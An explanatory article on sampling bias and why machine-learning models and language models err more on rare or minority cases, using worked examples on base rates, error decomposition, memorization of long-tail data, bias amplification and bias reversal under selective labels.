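# Sampling Bias and How AI Models Judge Minority Cases

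## Sampling bias and what it means to judge a minority case

Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the cases in a data set and the cases to which people apply what they learned from it. The term comes from statistics, where it describes surveys that reach some kinds of people more easily than others. It matters in artificial intelligence because most current systems learn from examples. A program that reads chest X-rays learns from the X-rays that hospitals kept, and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from text that people wrote and published. Both then encounter people and situations that were rare among the examples. A better sample would prevent some of their mistakes on these cases, but not all.

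### Samples, populations and two separate faults

A population is all the cases somebody wants to know about, and a sample is the part they record. Pew Research Center's *When surveying small populations, some approaches are more inclusive than others* explains that a small sample can describe a large population well if selection is random and every member has a known chance of being selected. Pew compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough to judge the pot if it has been stirred.

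Machine learning adds a complication because developers rarely control where their systems are used. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) therefore distinguish the target population the developers have in mind, the development sample of records they obtain, and the use population to which the finished system is applied. A sample that represents Boston well may be a poor match for Indianapolis. Or the target may be all adults with an infectious disease, while hospitals have records only of those who seemed ill enough to bring in.

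The terminology for sampling bias is not settled. According to *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024), researchers use "sampling bias" when a sample does not represent its target population and "representation bias" when it underrepresents part of that population, and an ISO technical report puts both under "selection bias". These labels tend to obscure the difference between two problems that need different remedies. *On the Origins of Sampling Bias* (Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues, 2025) calls them sample size bias, where a data set has too few records of a group to learn much about it, and underrepresentation bias, where the group's share of the data is smaller than its share of the population.

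Too few records can be a problem even when the sampling is perfect. Suppose, as Suresh and Guttag do, that a medical data set covers adults aged 18 to 40 and that 5% of them are pregnant. A perfectly representative sample will also be 5% pregnant, so a model will have far less data to learn from about pregnancy than about everything else. Survey researchers face the same problem. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans contains about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the country, which is too few to report on. Researchers usually interview more members of the small group than its share would warrant, then give each of those interviews less weight in the national total. This deliberately overrepresents the group in the raw data, but it improves the estimates. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* defends the practice against the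 suspicion that it rigs polls.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) shows the opposite combination, plenty of records but a wrong share, by comparing surveys of Covid vaccination with official counts. One survey, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. In one wave it had roughly 11,000 Black respondents, 6% of its sample, when Black adults were 12% of the population. A much smaller online panel of 995 people had only about 100 Black respondents, but they made up 10% of the panel. For a yes-or-no question, the margin of error is about ten points either way with 100 randomly chosen people and about one point with 11,000. These margins account only for chance, not for whether the survey reached the right people.

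More data does not reduce this kind of error. The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, and only the variance shrinks as the sample grows. In a blog exchange about *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), one of the paper's authors agreed that bias persists at any sample size and added that it becomes a larger part of the total error as the sample grows. This is why the paper found that the huge survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. On an evenly split question, a random sample of ten is typically off by about 16 percentage points.

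Matching a group's share of the population doesn't fully correct sampling bias either. In 2021 Pew Research Center compared three samples of online volunteers with three random samples, each of about 5,000 people. The volunteer samples had fixed quotas for age, sex, education, race and Hispanic ethnicity, and Pew weighted all six samples to the same population figures. The volunteer samples still missed official benchmarks by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the random samples. For Hispanic adults, the average errors were 10.9 and 3.7 points. Some of the error in the volunteer samples probably came from bogus respondents, since Pew has found people in such surveys who claim to be Hispanic and very likely are not. But volunteers may also differ from the rest of their group in ways that quotas don't measure.

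### What counts as a minority case

A minority case, for a model, is one that was uncommon in its training data, whether or not it involves a minority in society. Many image classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. According to Suresh and Guttag, about 45% of these came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, so an Indian wedding was a minority case for those classifiers.

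The most obvious kind of minority case is a member of a small or poorly documented group. The 2018 Gender Shades audit, for example, found that commercial face-analysis systems did markedly worse on darker-skinned women. Another kind is a patient with a rare condition, who may be ordinary in every other respect. A third is a minority opinion, which few people share but which may be held by someone from the largest group in the country.

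Atypical individuals are harder to identify, because they may belong to no group that anyone has named. If records contain 20 unrelated yes-or-no traits, and nine people in ten have the usual value for each, only about 12% of people will be usual in all 20. About 4% will be unusual in five or more, and these people may share no unusual traits, since there are 15,504 ways to choose five traits out of 20. Each of them still has the usual value for most traits. An audit that compares error rates for men and women, or for older and younger patients, can show no disparity even when the model does badly on nearly all of that 4%.

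### From training examples to probabilities

A classifier is a program that learns to assign cases to categories from records that pair features (age, blood pressure, an image) with a label (ill or healthy). For each record, the model gives each label a probability, and the training procedure applies a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls, usually the negative logarithm of that probability. Training adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the average penalty over all the records. If 30 of 1,000 otherwise identical records are labelled "ill", the average penalty is smallest when the model gives "ill" a probability of exactly 0.03. In practice few records are identical, so the model pools records it treats as similar, and its prediction for an unusual case depends mostly on the more common cases pooled with it.

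A language model is trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, by spreading a total probability of 1 over every candidate in its vocabulary. If passages that begin "the clinic is twenty minutes away by" continue with "car" 90 times in 100, "bus" nine times and "boat" once, a model that has learned them well will give roughly those probabilities. These are frequencies in text, and some groups write more than others, so the share of people who are islanders dependent on the boat may be higher or lower than 1 in 100.

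Somebody has to choose a rule for turning a probability into a decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest version for loans and job applications, in which the decision is yes when the score exceeds a fixed threshold and no otherwise. A false positive is a yes for a case whose true answer is no, and a false negative is a no for a case whose true answer is yes. The false positive rate is the share of true noes that the system gets wrong, and the false negative rate is the share of true yeses that it gets wrong. In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, applicants fear a false negative, which is a refusal to someone who would have repaid, while the lender may worry more about false positives.

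Overall accuracy can hide both. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, a program that labels everybody healthy is right 99.9% of the time but has a false negative rate of 100%.

### When discounting a rare possibility is correct

A model can be right to doubt a rare diagnosis. Suppose a test catches 90% of the people who have a condition and wrongly flags 1% of those who do not. The chance that someone who tests positive is ill depends on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is before anyone looks at the individual evidence. Here are 100,000 people in a general screening programme, where one in 1,000 is ill, and 100,000 in a specialist clinic, where one in 50 is.

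| | Screening, 1 in 1,000 | Clinic, 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 100 | 2,000 |
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Healthy and flagged | 999 | 980 |
| Chance that a flagged person is ill | about 8% | about 65% |

In the screening programme, the 1% of healthy people who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90 real cases. A model that gives a flagged person an 8% chance of illness is therefore right, but some doctors would mistakenly feel sure of the diagnosis. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed a problem of this type. It also gives a real example from Germany's public health institute, in which a positive result on a rapid Covid test with fixed properties meant a 2.0% chance of infection when five people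 in 10,000 had the virus, and an 81.6% chance when 1,000 in 10,000 did.

If the clinic uses the screening programme's model without adjusting it, the model will still give every flagged patient an 8% chance of being ill, when the true figure is 65%. If the software classifies patients as ill only above 50%, it will miss all 1,800 cases that the test flagged, as well as the 200 that the test missed. The same error can occur within a single population if a condition is rare overall but common in one group, and the model applies the overall rate to everyone.

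Writing the calculation in odds shows where it can go wrong. The odds of illness after a positive test are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence. A positive result has a 90% chance in an ill person and a 1% chance in a healthy one, so the strength is 90. At the clinic the odds beforehand are 1 to 49, so the odds afterwards are 90 to 49, a probability of about 65%.

A wrong base rate makes the starting odds wrong but doesn't change the 90. This is the easiest fault to fix, because the correction takes one number and no new patients. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained neural networks for 30 medical image tasks, then varied how common each class was in the test images. Adjusting the outputs with an estimate of the new rates reduced wrong decisions by a quarter on average, compared with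 unadjusted outputs. They went from balanced to imbalanced data, the reverse of the clinic example, but the arithmetic is the same in both directions. The correction assumes that the disease looks the same in both places. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats a test's sensitivity and specificity (its success rates on the ill and on the healthy) as stable for practical purposes, but notes that they can vary with the population. Few developers seem to make the correction. Of 53 papers that had used the same image collections, Godau and colleagues found one that mentioned recalibrating. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for spotting early cancer in the gullet, still describes the problem as insufficiently addressed.

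A model can also have the right base rate but give the evidence too little weight. Suppose its training data included so few ill patients of a certain kind that it learned an evidence strength of 9 instead of 90. At the clinic, it would give a flagged patient a 16% chance of being ill instead of 65%. Adjusting the base rate wouldn't fix this error because the base rate was already right, but more records of such patients might.

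The remaining fault is in the decision rule. Many systems report the most probable answer, a rule called argmax. In the screening programme that answer is "healthy" for everyone, flagged or not, even though the flagged people's 8% probability of illness is accurate. Whether 8% should prompt a follow-up depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing an illness is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, follow-up is worthwhile above about 5%, so all 1,089 flagged people should get it. A language model that always gives its most probable answer has the same defect, since it may correctly assign a minority view a probability of 30% and still never output it.

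### Bad data and structural distortion

Better records can fix only some of these errors. An error that remains after developers add more, cleaner or better balanced records of the same kind is a structural distortion. The argmax rule is a clear example, because even perfect data would not change it.

Suresh and Guttag use two invented colleagues to illustrate the difference between faults in sampling and faults in measurement. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other builds a model to pick laboratory technicians from their CVs, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. The model marks women down. He collects many more records of women, but the model doesn't improve because people had rated women lower in the new records as well. *A Framework for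 Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of the framework, explains more formally that sampling determines which cases enter the data and measurement determines what is recorded about each, so changing the sampling probably won't fix a fault in the measurement. The rating is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters, here the ability to do the job.

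Experiments support taking biased labels more seriously than the number of minority cases in the data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used seven data sets covering topics such as income, reoffending and skin disease. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, switched that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, or varied how easily a model could infer a person's group from the other features. They left the test data unchanged. Removing people did less harm than the literature had led them to expect, while biased labels could do far more when combined with features that revealed the group. This makes sense, since a model can mark a group down only if something in the record indicates who belongs to it.

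I would not read this as a licence to ignore who is in the data.

The result is expected where the same signs predict the outcome in every group, because a model can then learn about the missing people from everybody else. It is less reassuring where the signs differ. Levels of HbA1c, the blood measure doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes. Suresh and Guttag argue that a single model of diabetic complications may suit no group best, even if all are equally represented.

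The distinction between bad data and structural distortion depends on the words "of the same kind". A different kind of data, such as how well people did the job, could solve the problem for the man hiring technicians, but he would have it only for the candidates somebody had already chosen to hire. Statisticians call such records selective labels. Baumann describes the same problem in criminal justice. If judges released far fewer people from some groups, the data on who reoffends after release will under-represent those groups, and a model can fit that data very accurately and still be affected by the judges' choices.

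## Theory: why a model trained on averages errs more on minorities

One of Suresh and Guttag's two invented colleagues improved her model by adding records of women, and the other did not. Statistical theory can partly predict that difference from how models learn. Standard training minimizes the average error over all the examples, and is called empirical risk minimization or, more plainly, average-loss training. Averaging is a choice, as Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022) note in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, since a developer could instead minimize the error of the worst-off group. Under average-loss training, a change that causes eight extra mistakes in a small group but prevents nine elsewhere counts as an improvement.

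### The three parts of a group's error

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts. To see what they are, imagine that a developer draws many training sets of the same size from the same source and trains a model on each. The models will make somewhat different predictions about any one patient. Estimator bias is the distance between their average prediction and the best prediction that anyone could make from the patient's recorded features and group. Estimator variance is the scatter of the individual models around their own average. Irreducible error, which Chen and colleagues call noise, is what even the best prediction gets wrong, because people with identical records can have different outcomes. For squared error the parts simply add up:

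expected error = (estimator bias)² + estimator variance + irreducible error

Suppose 30% of patients with a certain record are ill, and half of the possible training sets lead to a prediction of 20% and half to 30%. The average prediction is 25%, so the squared bias is 0.05², or 0.0025. The variance is also 0.0025, and the irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The total error is 0.215, nearly all of which would remain however many such records the developer collected. "Bias" here is a statistical term that doesn't imply prejudice. It also differs from sampling bias, which is a property of the data.

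The gap in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in their irreducible error, bias and variance terms. These differences can offset one another, so a small group may have high variance and still get more accurate predictions than everyone else.

More records reduce variance, especially where records are scarce. A more flexible model can reduce estimator bias, but only new variables can reduce the irreducible error. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, stress that underrepresentation can affect variance and estimator bias but never the irreducible error. They give several reasons why the irreducible error might differ between groups. For instance, breast tissue obscures part of a chest X-ray, and fluctuating hormone levels affect many diagnoses in women but often go unrecorded. Chen and colleagues prove that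 if the irreducible errors differ, giving both groups the same expected error requires either measuring something new or making the predictions worse than they need to be.

Scatter among the possible models can reduce error when error is a count of wrong answers instead of a squared distance. If most of the models misjudge a patient whom the best rule would get right, scatter helps her because it makes some of them right by accident. Suppose 60% of the models trained on small samples get her wrong. More data makes the models agree more closely, and if the estimator bias remains, nearly all of them will get her wrong.

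To estimate how much more data would help, Chen and colleagues fit a learning curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ to each group's error, where n is the number of training records. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, made up of irreducible error and any remaining estimator bias. They tested this on 32,561 census records, using a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among people who earned that much, the model missed 39% of men and 45% of women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut this gap in false negative rates by 40%. From the fitted curves, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and about 8 points in false positive rates.

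These floors are uncertain because the shrinking term determines most of the curve's shape at practical sample sizes. A remaining gap might come from managers and executives, among whom the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suspect that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men, in which case finer job categories might help more than data on more people.

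Their other two data sets gave different results. In one, a model predicted from clinical notes which of 25,879 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Its predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, even though White patients made up 71%. In the other, a model predicted the ratings of book reviews, and its average squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted curves suggested that collecting more reviews of the less represented gender could close this gap completely. So a group's share of the data does not reliably predict its error rate, and is even less reliable for predicting whether more records would help.

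The decomposition assumes that new records come from the same source as the old ones. Chen and colleagues also leave biased labels out of their analysis. If the labels are systematically wrong for one group, more data will bring the model closer to the wrong answers. Petersen and colleagues point out that a test set with the same errors won't reveal this problem.

### One cut-off for two groups

Average-loss training can produce estimator bias even when the records are good. Suppose scores on a blood test are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Of 1,000 patients, 900 belong to a majority group whose members are ill if they score above 50, and 100 belong to a minority group whose members are ill if they score above 40. Every patient is labelled correctly, but the model's only input is the score, and it has to use a single cut-off for everyone.

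For each point the cut-off drops from 50 to 40, the model wrongly flags nine more healthy majority patients as ill and misses one fewer ill minority patient. Average error is therefore lowest at a cut-off of 50.

| Rule | Majority misjudged | Minority misjudged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 50 | 0 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 10 |
| One cut-off at 45 | 45 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 50 |
| One cut-off at 40 | 90 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90 |
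| 50 for the majority, 40 for the minority | 0 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 0 |

A cut-off of 50 is right for 99% of all patients, but it misjudges 10% of the minority. All ten of these people are ill, so the model misses a sixth of the 60 minority patients who need treatment. With ten times more data it would miss 100 out of 600. Even raising the minority's share to 40% wouldn't help, because each point off the cut-off would still add six mistakes for every four it removed. (If the risk of illness rose gradually with the score instead of jumping at one point, the cut-off would shift gradually as the minority's share grew.)

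A developer could give the two groups equal weight in training. Lowering the cut-off by one point would then raise the majority's error rate by exactly as much as it reduced the minority's, so every cut-off from 40 to 50 would have the same weighted average error. Training could therefore select 50 as easily as 45, which gives each group a 5% error rate. Training to minimise the worst-off group's error rate would select 45. Compared with a cut-off of 50, this would catch five more ill people in the minority but cause 45 false alarms in the majority.

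Reporting probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers doesn't solve the problem either. Of the 100 patients who score between 40 and 50, ten are ill, so a well-trained model would give each of them a 10% chance of illness. That is accurate on average, but the true chance is 100% for the minority patients and zero for the rest.

Only a rule that can tell the groups apart can remove the error. By Chen and colleagues' definitions, all of this error is estimator bias, because their best prediction can use group membership, which is unavailable to this model.

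Something similar happens with real diabetes risk scores. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used American health survey data on 18,000 adults to build one model that included race and ethnicity and one that did not. They treated screening as worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the model without race estimated a risk of about 1.15%, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. Overall, it would have left unscreened nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and it would have screened about 9% of White patients for whom screening was not worthwhile. The model that included race avoided these systematic errors. There are still reasons to leave race out of medicine, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention one, the danger of encouraging biological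 determinism.

They also argue against equalizing error rates. With the better model and a single threshold of 1.5%, screening would miss 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both figures to 0.7%, but only by screening low-risk White patients and not screening Asian patients at fairly high risk.

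Unlike the model in the cut-off example, a real neural network is rarely restricted to one number and one threshold. If anything in its input reveals a patient's group, it can in principle learn a separate rule for each group, but it may not. Petersen and colleagues cite chest X-ray experiments in which networks that could probably have learned the best rule for both sexes still did worse on whichever sex was scarce in training. They attribute this to the small number of minority records, the majority's weight in the average, and training methods that adjust a model step by step and may never reach the best rule.

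When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group in preliminary tests, the error rates of both groups rose because neither model could learn from the other group's records. Separating the groups reduced estimator bias but increased variance. More surprisingly, when Petersen and colleagues replaced some of the men with women in the training data for a model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, the results improved slightly for both sexes. They suggest that this can happen when the same signs predict the disease in both groups but are clearer in one of them.

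### Learning a rare case from one example

Many minority cases belong to groups that make up less than a tenth of the data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats data as a mixture of subpopulations, a few of them common and a very large number rare. Statisticians call this pattern a long tail. In a collection of bird photographs, one subpopulation might be a single species seen from below against the sky.

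Feldman assumes that a model often can't label a subpopulation correctly until it has been trained on at least one member. In a sample of n examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of these have a true frequency of about 1 in n, so they will probably come up again when people use the model. Others are so rare that they will almost never recur, and a few of the single examples have the wrong label. With only one example of each, the learner can't distinguish these cases. A model that fit none of them would lose accuracy on the subpopulations that do recur, so the best strategy is to fit them all, including the useless ones.

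To fit an example that the rest of the data could not have predicted, a model must memorize it. Feldman defines the memorization of an example as the probability that a model trained with it labels it correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. If these probabilities are 95% and 15%, the memorization score is 0.8.

Feldman's main theorem is that the expected error of any learning method is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ times the number of single examples (the only ones from their subpopulation in the training data) that the method gets wrong. Here τ₁ is the expected true frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. Feldman works this out for 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples under Zipf's law, where the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples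 are then single, and each one that the model fails to fit lowers accuracy by about 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples. With ten possible labels, failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points to a lowest achievable error of about 15%.

This contradicts the traditional advice to stop a model from fitting every oddity in its data. Developers do that through regularization, which penalizes complexity, or by compressing the finished model. Some also use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. All of these methods limit memorization, and Feldman shows that doing so can increase error more for some groups than for others. In one example, two groups each contain 5,000 subpopulations, but one group has 50,000 training examples and the other has 10,000. Limiting the memorization score to 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points of error in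 the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller.

A balanced data set can still leave the more varied group worse off. When both groups supply 50,000 examples but one has 25,000 subpopulations and the other has 5,000, the more varied group loses about 3.1 points and the other loses 1.5.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. Retraining a network without each image in turn would have taken too long, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet. They gave each image a memorization score, which is how much more often networks trained on that image classified it correctly than networks trained without it. About 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing these images reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random reduced it by 2.6.

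That difference is modest, partly because the memorized images included mislabelled and meaningless ones. Feldman and Zhang found more direct evidence in individual pairs of training and test images. For 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set, the chance of a correct answer depended substantially on particular memorized training images, and for 1,298 of these it depended on only one. In most of the pairs they looked at, the two pictures were visibly alike. Cleaning the data by deleting its oddest images might have removed some of the training images that these answers depended on.

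Later work both extends and questions the theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the results as support, but says it is unclear how far the theorems apply to more typical data sets. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes the score itself. If two nearly identical odd images are both in the training data, a network may memorize both, but neither gets a high score, because leaving one out still leaves the other. On this view, the score measures how much an example helps with similar cases, which is close to what the theory was supposed to explain. The paper also finds that, on a standard set of small photographs, less memorization is not directly linked to better performance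 on new images. This weakens the claim that networks do well because they memorize, but does less damage to the narrower finding that some test images depend on a single training image.

Feldman also assumes that an example teaches a model about its own subpopulation and little else. But people usually combine several traits, and each trait may appear in the training data even if the combination does not. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study a model that adds up the effects of separate features. They prove that it can learn certain features from one appearance each and then predict well on cases that combine several of them, even if no training example did. When the labels are noisy, the extra error grows only in proportion to the number of such features.

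This is encouraging for atypical individuals whose traits are each fairly familiar, but only if the effects add up. The model would fail, for example, on two drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together. The design of a network also matters. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to add up three handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others. A network that processed each digit separately before combining them did well on combinations it had never seen, while one that took in all three images at once did much worse.

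### When a shared model widens the gap

Some groups are harder to predict than others even when each has its own model. Researchers call it bias amplification when a model makes an existing difference larger, but they measure it in several ways. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of students who are learning English, subtracts the gap between groups in the training data from the gap in the model's predictions. If 30% of native speakers and 20% of learners earned high scores in the training data, and the model predicts 33% and 15%, the gap grows from 10 to 18 percentage points, an amplification of 8 points.

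*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares errors instead of scores. It takes the gap in error between two groups when one model is trained on everybody, and divides it by the gap when a separate model is trained and tested on each group. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification. If the separate models have errors of 4 and 6, and the shared model has errors of 3 and 9, the ratio is 6 divided by 2, or 3.

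A high ratio doesn't always mean that a group is worse off. A shared model with errors of 1 and 4 would have a ratio of 1.5, even though both groups had gained from it. The ratio also becomes very large when the separate models have nearly equal errors, so it helps to look at the errors themselves as well.

The theory covers two groups, which can make up any shares of the data. Each person has numerical features that follow bell curves, and the spread of the curves can differ between groups. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, and the weights and amount of noise can also differ between groups. The model is ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while penalizing large weights. A second version first mixes the features at random into a chosen number of new ones, which imitates a simple neural network of adjustable size.

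A simple example shows why balanced data may not be enough. It has one feature, two groups of equal size, unlimited records and no noise. The outcome rises by 1 for each unit of the feature in group A and by 4 in group B, and the feature's variance is 2 in group A and 1 in group B. Average-loss training gives more influence to the group whose feature varies more, because a wrong slope produces larger errors there. The best shared slope is (2 × 1 + 1 × 4) ÷ 3 = 2. The average squared error is then 2 × (2 − 1)² = 2 in group A and 1 × (2 − 4)² = 4 in group B. A separate model for each group would make no errors. This is the same problem as with the cut-off, although here the disadvantaged group is not a minority.

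Subramonian and colleagues analyse the harder case in which records are limited, and check their formulas against simulations. The shared model could amplify the gap even when the groups were equally large and the data contained no misleading correlations. Larger models didn't reliably help. When there were more features than training records, the ratio settled above 1 as the models grew, and it settled much higher when the number of features was close to the number of records. Error could also jump when a model had just enough adjustable settings to fit every record exactly, so the smooth learning curves of Chen and colleagues are an idealization.

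A gap can also persist in very large models if some features vary only within the minority. Majority records then give no information about what those features mean, and enlarging the model does not add informative records. In the simulations, the minority's error levelled off above the majority's for some combinations of features and records, and the difference was larger when the two groups shared fewer features.

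Training one model on both groups can also narrow the gap. Subramonian and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on handwritten digits coloured red or green at random, with wrong labels on 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green. Networks trained separately on each colour had very different error rates, because so many of the green labels were wrong. A single network trained on both colours did about equally well on each, because what it learned from the more accurately labelled red digits also applied to the green ones. This seems to be the same benefit that Petersen and colleagues suspected in their brain-scan study, and it requires the correct rule to be the same for both groups.

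Regularization looks better in this theory than in Feldman's. The ratio stayed close to 1 with a heavy penalty or a short training run, and in large models it rose as the penalty was relaxed. The two results are compatible because a ratio of 1 means only that the shared model's gap is no larger than the gap between separate models. Heavily penalized models, shared or separate, could all do badly on rare cases.

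The theory describes a much simpler setting than a modern network. It assumes that the data are roughly bell-shaped with no missing values, and that developers know who belongs to which group. Its simplified network is also linear, so it can only add up features, while real networks can learn that one feature matters only when another is present. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that amplification might work differently in nonlinear networks. Their digit experiment used a real network and matched the theory's predictions, but it tested only the case in which sharing helps. The theory is more useful for showing that balanced data and larger models can fail than for predicting how much they will fail in a particular system.

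### Selective labels and bias reversal

Selective labels, such as job performance that a firm knows only for the people it hired, are a form of sampling bias. Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that, under certain conditions, a model trained on prejudiced decisions reverses the prejudice, contrary to the usual expectation that it will repeat it.

Their main example is police searches. An officer sees some details that are recorded, such as a pedestrian's age and the time and place, and others that aren't, such as nervous behaviour. The officer searches people who seem likely enough to be carrying contraband, but a biased officer sets a lower threshold for Black pedestrians. A developer then trains a model on the completed searches to predict, from race and the other recorded details, whether a search will find contraband.

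Suppose that Black and White pedestrians look identical in the records apart from race. Half of each group are nervous, which the records don't show, and 30% of the nervous people carry contraband, compared with 2% of the calm ones. The true rate is 16% in both groups. If officers search White pedestrians only when the chance of finding contraband is at least 20%, they will search only the nervous ones, and 30% of those searches will succeed. If their threshold for Black pedestrians is below 2%, they will search all of them, and 16% of those searches will succeed. A model trained on these searches will estimate the risk at 30% for White pedestrians and 16% for Black pedestrians, so a search policy based on it would favour the group that the police had treated worse. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

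Much depends on which quantity the developer asks the model to predict. Here is what the model would learn about Black pedestrians in the same example:

| What the model predicts | Officers use the same bar for everyone | Officers search every Black pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 30% | 16% |
| Being searched | 50% | 100% |
| Being searched and found with contraband | 15% | 16% |

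In the second and third rows, more police bias makes the prediction less favourable, as is usually expected. The model in the second row imitates the officers' decisions, and Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring software often train on past decisions in this way. The third row shows the result when a developer counts everyone who was not searched as innocent. Rambachan and Roth cite similar practices in medicine, where a patient who was never tested may be recorded as not having the disease.

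The reversal can also occur when the disadvantaged group has few records. If a manager holds Black applicants to a higher standard, few of them will be hired, but those few will be unusually good in ways that their CVs don't show. A model trained on the performance of past employees will then overrate Black applicants in general. More favourable predictions aren't necessarily more accurate. In the search example, the officers' bias brings the prediction for Black pedestrians down to the true rate, but in the hiring example, the manager's bias moves the prediction for Black applicants further from the truth.

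Bias reversal requires that outcomes are known only for the people selected, that the decision-maker applies a different bar to one group, and that the decision-maker has relevant information missing from the data. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the outcome itself is recorded without bias, which would be false if officers planted evidence or ignored it. Random errors in the officers' judgement don't necessarily overturn the result, but it could fail if officers relied on a stereotype and misjudged how suspicious people were, instead of knowingly using a lower bar. Removing race from the model changes little if the other features reveal it. If they reveal it only partly, removing it can shift the result in either direction.

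Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. The records list the officers' reasons for each stop, which Rambachan and Roth withheld from the final model to represent the officers' private information. They then deleted some of the searches to imitate different degrees of police bias. As the simulated bias increased, the model put fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk when it predicted contraband among people searched, but more when it predicted either of the other two quantities. The simulated officers followed exactly the rule that the theory assumes, so this is not evidence that bias reversal has occurred in any police system in use.

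The theorem also applies to the best possible predictor with unlimited data. A real network trained on the few Black employees of a prejudiced firm would have high estimator variance, which could easily be larger than the effect. More records would reduce that variance but would not change the table, because its figures already assume unlimited records. The missing information is what officers would have found on the people they let pass, and they could get it only by searching some people regardless of suspicion.

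## Theory: how language-model training favours the common answer

Developers train a chatbot in stages. The first stage, pretraining, is the next-word prediction described earlier, and it produces a base model. Developers then usually train the model to imitate example answers, followed by preference tuning, which trains it to give the answers that human raters prefer. Some of the finished model's output later ends up in the training data of other models. A rare answer can become rarer at each stage for a different reason, even if no records are false or mislabelled.

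### The pull of frequent answers

Some questions have one correct answer that anybody could work out, such as how many letters a list contains. How often that number appears in ordinary text ought to be irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that it affects a language model anyway. Their argument starts from Bayes' rule, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

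P(answer, given the question) ∝ P(question, given the answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second is how common the answer is in text generally. This is the odds calculation from the screening test, with frequency in text as the base rate. If only one answer could fit, the first factor would be zero for all the others and frequency would not matter. But a neural network almost never assigns an answer a probability of exactly zero, so several answers remain possible, and frequency helps determine which one the model favours.

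Suppose a model is counting a list of 29 letters, and its processing of the list favours 29 over 30 by three to one. If 30 is five times as common as 29 in text, the odds become three to five, and the model gives the wrong answer a probability of about 63%. If it processed the list well enough to favour 29 by 1,000 to one, it would give the right answer a probability of 99.5%. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of mistake in GPT-4, which counted correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29. McCoy and colleagues found a similar pattern with simple ciphers.

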